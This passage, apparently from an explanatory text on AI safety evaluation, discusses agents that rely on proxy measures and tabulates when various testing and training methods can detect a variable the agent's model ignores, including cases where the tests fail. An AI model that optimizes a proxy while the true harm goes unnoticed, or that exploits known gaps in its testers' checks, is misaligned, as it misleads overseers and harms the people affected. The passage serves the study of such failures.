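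Designers have a reason to measure broad outcomes such as health, even if a narrower measurement seems sufficient. This won't help if the harm appears only after deployment, or if people report the proxy itself. For example, customers who wrongly believe their problem is solved will say they are satisfied, and a company that doesn't know such beliefs can be wrong will have no reason to check again a week later.

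The table compares the methods in the three situations.

| Method | The agent's sensors detect the variable, but its world model discards it | No sensor detects the variable | The testers lack the variable too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned behavioural test | Works if testers can create a distinguishing situation and measure the result | Works, and a list of the sensors may be enough | Fails |
| Random testing | Works with enough tests and accurate measurements | Works on the same conditions | Works only if testers measure a broader outcome that the variable affects |
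| Training on worst-case regret | Can teach the agent the variable if training reaches the right situations and the reward is correct | Makes the agent more cautious, at a cost | Helps only if the reward reflects the harm |
| Looking for patterns in errors | Works if the proxy has already failed in the data | Gives a warning, but the agent needs a new sensor | Can show that something is missing without identifying it |
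| Examining internal states | Can find the proxy, but gives weaker evidence that the variable is absent | Adds little to a list of the sensors | Can find the proxy, but testers won't know what is missing |
| Caution and asking for help | Works if the agent checks its raw sensor data for unfamiliar situations | Works only if the agent is cautious nearly all the time | Caution can still help, but an expert may give the wrong advice |
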